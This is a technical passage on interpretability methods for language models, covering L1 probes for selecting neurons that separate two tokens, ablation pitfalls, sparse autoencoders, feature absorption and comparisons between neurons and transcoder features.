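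The researchers found neuron 892 by patching, without an L1 probe. An L1 probe on the same contrast could use thousands of matched contexts instead of one pair of prompts. It would show whether the neuron separates " an" from " a" when the noun isn't a fruit, and which other neurons account for the cases it misses. If the probe didn't select neuron 892, the next step would be to check whether it had selected a correlated neuron instead.

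The choice of label would matter a great deal. The token " an" occurred about 12,000 times in the wider text but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times, so the model ranked another token first for at least 10,500 occurrences. A probe trained with the article in the text as its label could easily select neurons that track the right article where the model's top prediction is wrong.

An L1 probe might also select neurons that track the coming noun. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) finds a direction that represents how words sound and affects the choice between " a" and " an". It proposes that the model anticipates the next word and chooses the article to fit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looks for features that represent the planned word in Qwen 3 models. Strengthening these features made the model produce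 the word, but not necessarily with " a" or " an" before it. A neuron that represents the planned word could likewise predict the article very well but have little effect on whether the model produces it.

### Why an ablation may show no effect

In Gurnee and colleagues' study, removing single neurons that tracked facts about people had little effect. Such a neuron could be a by-product of the decision, because the model had already computed the fact in an earlier layer, or it could contribute to the decision alongside other neurons that carry the same information. Ablation alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

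Ablating a neuron can also have a real effect that is too small to change the answer. If A leads B by five logits and the neuron contributes one, the model still predicts A after the ablation, and accuracy doesn't change. Measuring the logit difference avoids this problem. Averaging may also hide the effect if the neuron is inactive on most examples, or the effect may appear at a later token that the experiment doesn't measure.

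Later layers can offset part of the change. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the contribution of a later neuron or direction $r$ to the verdict was roughly a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ here stands for the strength of the signal from the main neurons, not the penalty. It is 1 in the unmodified model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is reversed. Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. The authors call these 52 counterweights, since they oppose the main neurons in the normal model, and this opposition weakens when the signal does. The proportion may be different elsewhere, because the authors chose directions whose weights involved words for truth or falsity.

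In an invented example, a neuron adds 2 logits in favour of A, and a counterweight later in the model responds by subtracting 1.2. Ablating the neuron removes both contributions, so the logit difference falls by only 0.8. The drop is small because the counterweight no longer has the neuron's signal to oppose, but it could be mistaken for another part of the model compensating for the ablation. The direct effect of 2 measures the neuron's own contribution, while the total effect of 0.8 also includes the counterweight's response. With a stronger counterweight, the total effect could be zero even though the direct effect is large.

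Removing neurons can also have less effect in a larger model. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) removed neurons associated with agents, the people or things that perform an action. Performance on a test of who does what in a sentence fell by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small and by 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many parameters. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. As with the French neurons, the small effect doesn't rule out that the larger model uses the information, which may be spread over more neurons.

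### Testing the list as a group

Because of this redundancy, the neurons an L1 probe selects should be tested together as well as one at a time. Yavuz did this exhaustively for questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model must first identify the main character, Simba, to reach the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model answered only the first step.

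Patching the 12 selected neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma 3 1B. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of selected neurons. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model.

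Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer for 3 of the 10 questions that the full group changed in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. This was more common when the model had been less confident. It happened in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new data. It suggests that whether a list of neurons looks essential or dispensable can depend on how confident the model was on the chosen examples.

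Some of the effect also came from disruption alone. Giving the neurons their activations from a two-step question unrelated to Simba typically reduced the correct answer's lead by 85% to 92%. Comparing " a" with " an" allows a cleaner control. If a neuron carries the distinction, replacing its activation in an " an" context with one from another " an" context should leave the choice of article unchanged, while using one from an " a" context should change it. If both patches do equal damage, the neuron matters to the prediction, but there is no evidence that it carries the distinction.

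Ten neurons selected by an L1 probe have only 1,024 subsets, so one can run the same analysis on them. Adding up the effects of single neurons is a poor substitute. In Yavuz's two-step questions, the effect of a group was only about 80% of the sum of its members' separate effects.

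## Selecting from learned features instead of neurons

An L1 probe can only choose among the inputs it is given. If a model spreads the distinction between A and B over hundreds of neurons, no penalty will let the probe separate them well using only ten. An alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a large, unlabelled sample of the model's activations, then run the same probe on the SAE's latents.

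An SAE maps a vector of activations $x$ to a longer vector $f$ and back again:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $f$ is a latent. Its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder vector, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Many SAEs are trained on the residual stream instead of an MLP layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and Google's published SAEs for it include versions with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Often only 50 to 100 latents are active on a given token.

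### Two L1 penalties

The L1 penalty can appear twice in this procedure. A standard SAE minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \beta \sum_i |f_i|,$$

while the probe minimises its logistic loss plus $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$.

| | L1 on the probe's coefficients | L1 on the SAE's activations |
|---|---|---|
| What it shrinks | One weight per input, the same for every example | The latents' activations, which differ between examples |
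| Labels needed | Yes, A or B | None |
| Result | Few neurons or latents for one label | Few active latents on each token |

Sparse activations don't imply a sparse probe, nor does a sparse probe imply sparse activations. An SAE may activate only 50 latents per token, yet a probe may need more than 100 latents if different examples of A activate different ones. A probe can also rely on a single neuron that is active on every token.

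The SAE's L1 penalty shrinks activations by soft thresholding, just as the probe's penalty shrinks coefficients. Suppose one latent, with a decoder vector of length 1, reconstructs an input of size $z$ in that direction. The loss $(z-f)^2 + \beta f$ is lowest at $f = z - \beta/2$, or at zero if $z$ is below $\beta/2$. Some newer SAEs don't use this penalty. TopK SAEs, for instance, keep a fixed number of the largest latents and set the rest to zero.

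The width of an SAE also affects the probe's data. If 60 of 65,000 latents are active on each token, the average latent fires about once in 1,100 tokens, so many latents will never fire in a dataset of 1,000 examples. One can drop these immediately. The minimum number of firings recommended earlier for neurons matters even more for latents.

### Latents for first letters

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used an L1 probe in this way to choose latents that identify the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few solved examples followed by "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the residual stream at " dog". They then fitted a logistic probe with an L1 strength of 0.01 to the latents and kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights, for $k$ from 1 to 15. They also trained their own SAEs on two other models, using an L1 penalty on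 the activations with a strength of 2.5.

Most letters had one or two latents that clearly stood out. For finding the best single latent, the L1 probe gave nearly the same results as a simpler rule. This rule picks the latent whose encoder direction is most similar to an ordinary probe trained on the residual stream. No SAE matched the accuracy of that ordinary probe. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

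Increasing $k$ showed that some letters had more than one latent. In one SAE, going from one latent to two raised the F1 score for "L" by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. One latent fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm because both latents are easy to recognise. It would even help when comparing two tokens that differ only in capitalisation.

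### Feature absorption

The low recall had a more serious cause, which was that a latent for a particular word could fire in place of a more general one. In layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on " short". Latent 1085, which fired on variants of the word "short", fired instead.

A small calculation explains why training produces this. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activations are $s + t$ on " short" and $s$ on other S words. An SAE can represent them in two ways:

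| | S latent on " short" | "short" latent on " short" | S latent on other S words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents, decoder vectors $s$ and $t$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absorption, decoder vectors $s$ and $s + t$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Separate latents and absorption both reconstruct every input perfectly, but absorption needs only one active latent on " short". Suppose that 5% of inputs contain both features and 20% contain only $s$. The average sum of activations is then $2 \times 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.30$ with separate latents and 0.25 with absorption, so absorption gives a lower L1 penalty. If decoder vectors must have length 1, the "short" latent has to output 1.41 instead of 1, which raises the average with absorption to 0.27, still below 0.30.

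Chanin and colleagues prove the general version, in which any amount of absorption leaves the reconstruction perfect and more absorption always lowers the penalty. They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAE recovered the features exactly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. A TopK SAE with no L1 penalty showed the same pattern, so absorption is caused by the pressure to keep few latents active, whether that pressure comes from an L1 penalty or another method.

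In the real SAE, latent 1085's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When the researchers first removed the S direction from its decoder vector, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore still using first-letter information on " short", but anyone relying on latent 6510 would have missed it because it was in latent 1085.

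To measure how often this happens, they looked for tokens that the ordinary probe classified correctly but on which none of the chosen letter latents fired. They counted a case as absorption if the latent with the largest ablation effect was at least slightly aligned with the probe and its effect on the logit measure was at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the ordinary probe classified correctly.

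Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate rose with the number of latents and with sparsity, varied widely between letters and had no obvious pattern across layers. These rates are probably too low, because the count leaves out letter latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The count also covers only layers 0 to 17 of the model's 26, because in later layers attention has already moved the first letter to the position where the model answers.

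### What absorption does to a two-token comparison

Absorption can make a latent's activation differ between two tokens even when the model represents the relevant feature in both. Suppose A is " short" and B is another S word, and latent 6510 fires on B but not on A. The latent's average activation then differs between the tokens, so an L1 probe may select it. Someone reading the list of selected latents would conclude that the model treats only B as an S word.

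It can also hide a real difference. If B is " dog", latent 6510 is inactive on both tokens, so the probe can't select it at any $\lambda$. The tokens " short" and " dog" differ in their first letter, but the list would probably contain only latents for the two words. In a reading comparison, such a list is almost uninformative, because a latent that fires on " short" indicates only which token the model has read.

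A prediction comparison has a subtler version of the problem. One latent might fire when a word with an initial vowel sound is coming, and another before the phrase " an hour". If the phrase latent absorbs the general one, the general latent will not fire before " an hour", and its recall will look poor because of how the latents were learned, not because of anything in the model.

There is a fairly cheap check. Fit an ordinary ridge probe with weights $w$ on the original activations, and collect the examples that it classifies correctly but on which the selected latents are inactive. For every other active latent on those examples, compute the share of the probe's signal that it supplies:

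$$\frac{f_i\,(d_i \cdot w)}{x \cdot w},$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector. Chanin and colleagues suggest this as a substitute for ablation that also works in late layers. One should centre the activations first, since otherwise the denominator depends on an arbitrary origin. A large share from a single latent points to absorption, and that latent belongs on the list.

### Accuracy on 113 probing tasks

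Absorption matters less if probes on latents still work better than the alternatives. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Twenty-one were Gurnee and colleagues' compound-word tasks, such as recognising "social security", and the others covered subjects such as news headlines, grammar, sentiment and programming languages. Most experiments used the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B after layer 20, at the last token of each prompt.

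For the SAE probe, they kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean differences and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to them. They compared this probe with five methods that use the original activations: ridge logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. Choosing on validation data avoids trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test set.

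With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. They did not help with as few as two training examples or with very unbalanced classes. Ordinary logistic regression beat them in direct comparisons when labels were randomly flipped and when the test data differed from the training data.

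How often the SAE probe won depended on the baselines. Letting it use each latent's maximum over the whole prompt, instead of its value at the last token, raised the share of tasks on which it beat the last-token baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from several tokens.

The study is strong evidence against using SAEs to build more accurate classifiers, but weaker evidence about whether they help produce a short list of units for a person to inspect. The winning baselines generally use every dimension of the residual stream, so their weights do not single out a few units. The study also did not compare latents with MLP neurons.

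Some failures would also matter less when separating two exact tokens. The best latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English phrase. That is a serious fault if the goal is to recognise the idea of a living room, but a latent tied to one spelling may be the right kind for separating tokens, since a token is an entry in a vocabulary.

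Readable latents can also reveal a bad dataset. In a task to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text, one latent with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. They could have found this without an SAE, since their ordinary probe was also most active on punctuation in general text. Still, the example is a good reason to check what the selected units respond to before trusting a high score.

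### Neurons against transcoder features

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* later ran the missing comparison on the same 113 tasks. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. For each task, the researchers used mean difference to choose one neuron or one transcoder feature. The table shows the average AUC for four of the eight models.

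| Model | One neuron | One transcoder feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.856 | 0.845 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.851 | 0.780 |

Neurons did at least as well as learned features in all eight comparisons. The scores for both are somewhat inflated because the best layer for each task was chosen using the test data. Each probe had only one input, so the L1 penalty played no part in the selection.

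Transcoders consistently did better than neurons only on the compound-word tasks, which are the closest to a comparison of tokens. On the larger set of 1,500 word pairs, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases, whereas for neurons it almost never did. This result depends heavily on the transcoder's training method. In Qwen 3 4B, two methods gave the same AUC, but the text contained the right pair in 21.7% of cases with one and 2.6% with the other.

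Learned features also add a source of instability that neurons don't have. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 256,000 features per transcoder, about 20,400 (8%) had a close match in the other run. Of those, 12,600 were "neuron features", whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. The features an L1 probe selects can therefore change when someone retrains the dictionary, even if the language model and the examples stay the same. A selected feature may be more likely to have a match than the 8% figure suggests, because the reproducible features fire more often than the rest.

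Some of what a transcoder finds beyond individual neurons is more than an accident of training. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, but each also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. In such a case, a probe on latents would give a clear list, while a probe on neurons would give a confusing one. The paper calls this evidence preliminary and leaves open whether the model itself represents such features.

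### Circuits made of neurons

The strongest argument for staying with neurons comes from Arora and colleagues, whose benchmark of subject-verb agreement is close to a two-token comparison. Each example pairs two sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and the measure is the difference between the logits of two verb forms, here "are" and "is".

They argue that earlier studies of circuits underrated neurons because those studies used the MLP layer's output, $W_{\text{out}}a$, as their "neurons". Only the activations $a$, before this down projection, have a privileged basis. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from $a$ were about 100 times smaller than equally effective circuits built from $W_{\text{out}}a$. An L1 probe fitted to the layer's output would have the same problem.

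A circuit here is a set of units, where the same neuron at two token positions counts as two. Let $m$ be the average lead of the correct verb over the other one. To score a circuit $C$, one replaces every unit outside it with its average activation:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the lead with every unit replaced. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the units inside the circuit replaced and the rest left alone. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. For example, if the lead is 5 logits in the full model, 1 with every unit replaced, 4.6 with only the circuit kept and 1.4 with only the circuit replaced, then faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

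Arora and colleagues ranked each unit by multiplying its change in activation between the paired sentences by an estimate of how strongly the logit difference responds to it. When they estimated this response with integrated gradients, which average it over several intermediate activations, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. This difference disappeared when they used RelP, which takes one pass through a locally linear version of the model, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures.

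This shows that a small set of neurons can carry a choice between two tokens, but not that an L1 probe would find that set. RelP ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the output, while the probe ranks them by how well they separate examples. The claim that neurons match SAEs also rests mainly on one model. For Gemma 2, the paper says only that neurons are competitive with SAE latents and close most of the gap. Even 200 units are too many for a person to interpret easily, as the paper acknowledges.

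*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that keeping only the most active neurons in each layer makes the model's predictions worse than using transcoders does. With a trained linear correction for each layer's output, the neurons gave better predictions than the transcoders. Their reconstruction error remained higher, which suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on predictions. But training a correction gives up part of the advantage of neurons, which otherwise need no training. At practical circuit sizes, Google's transcoders for Gemma still accounted for a larger share of a prediction than neurons did.

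The dispute could look different for models trained to be sparse from the start. Arora and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 work on transformers with sparse weights as evidence that this kind of sparsity makes a model easier to interpret. It limits the connections inside the language model, unlike the two L1 penalties above. It doesn't help with existing models that have dense weights.

### Choosing for one pair of tokens

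For a prediction comparison such as " a" against " an", neurons are a better starting point than learned features. They are already part of the model, they have no reconstruction error that could lose part of the distinction, and their output weights give their direct effect on the two logits. In models with gated MLP layers, it is worth giving the probe each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate inputs, because the two often respond to different things.

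Latents are better when the distinction depends on a particular phrase or meaning, as with " bank" before a passage about rivers or about loans, or when the neurons on the list respond to so many things that nobody can describe them. They are also better when one has only residual-stream activations, whose individual axes mean little. The SAE should have a fairly large number of active latents per token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such SAEs gave better probes and that the total number of latents hardly mattered. Chanin and colleagues found less absorption in these SAEs.

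If a suitable transcoder exists for the layer, using both costs little. It is best to fit two separate probes on the same examples and splits. A single probe with both kinds of input would often keep only one of a neuron and its near-copy among the features. Then compare each selected feature with the selected neurons:

- If its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.7 with the same neuron's, the two probes have found the same thing. The feature may still be easier to read. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, such features typically fired about a third as often as their neurons.
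- If it matches no single neuron, check whether a few neurons together account for its direction, as with "red". If they do, ablate those neurons as a group.
- If it matches nothing, look for it in a second transcoder trained from different starting weights, and test its effect on logit(A) − logit(B) before putting it on the list.

Subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the original activations is a better way to ablate an SAE latent than replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction. With the replacement, the reconstruction error also changes the logits, and one can't tell its effect from the latent's.
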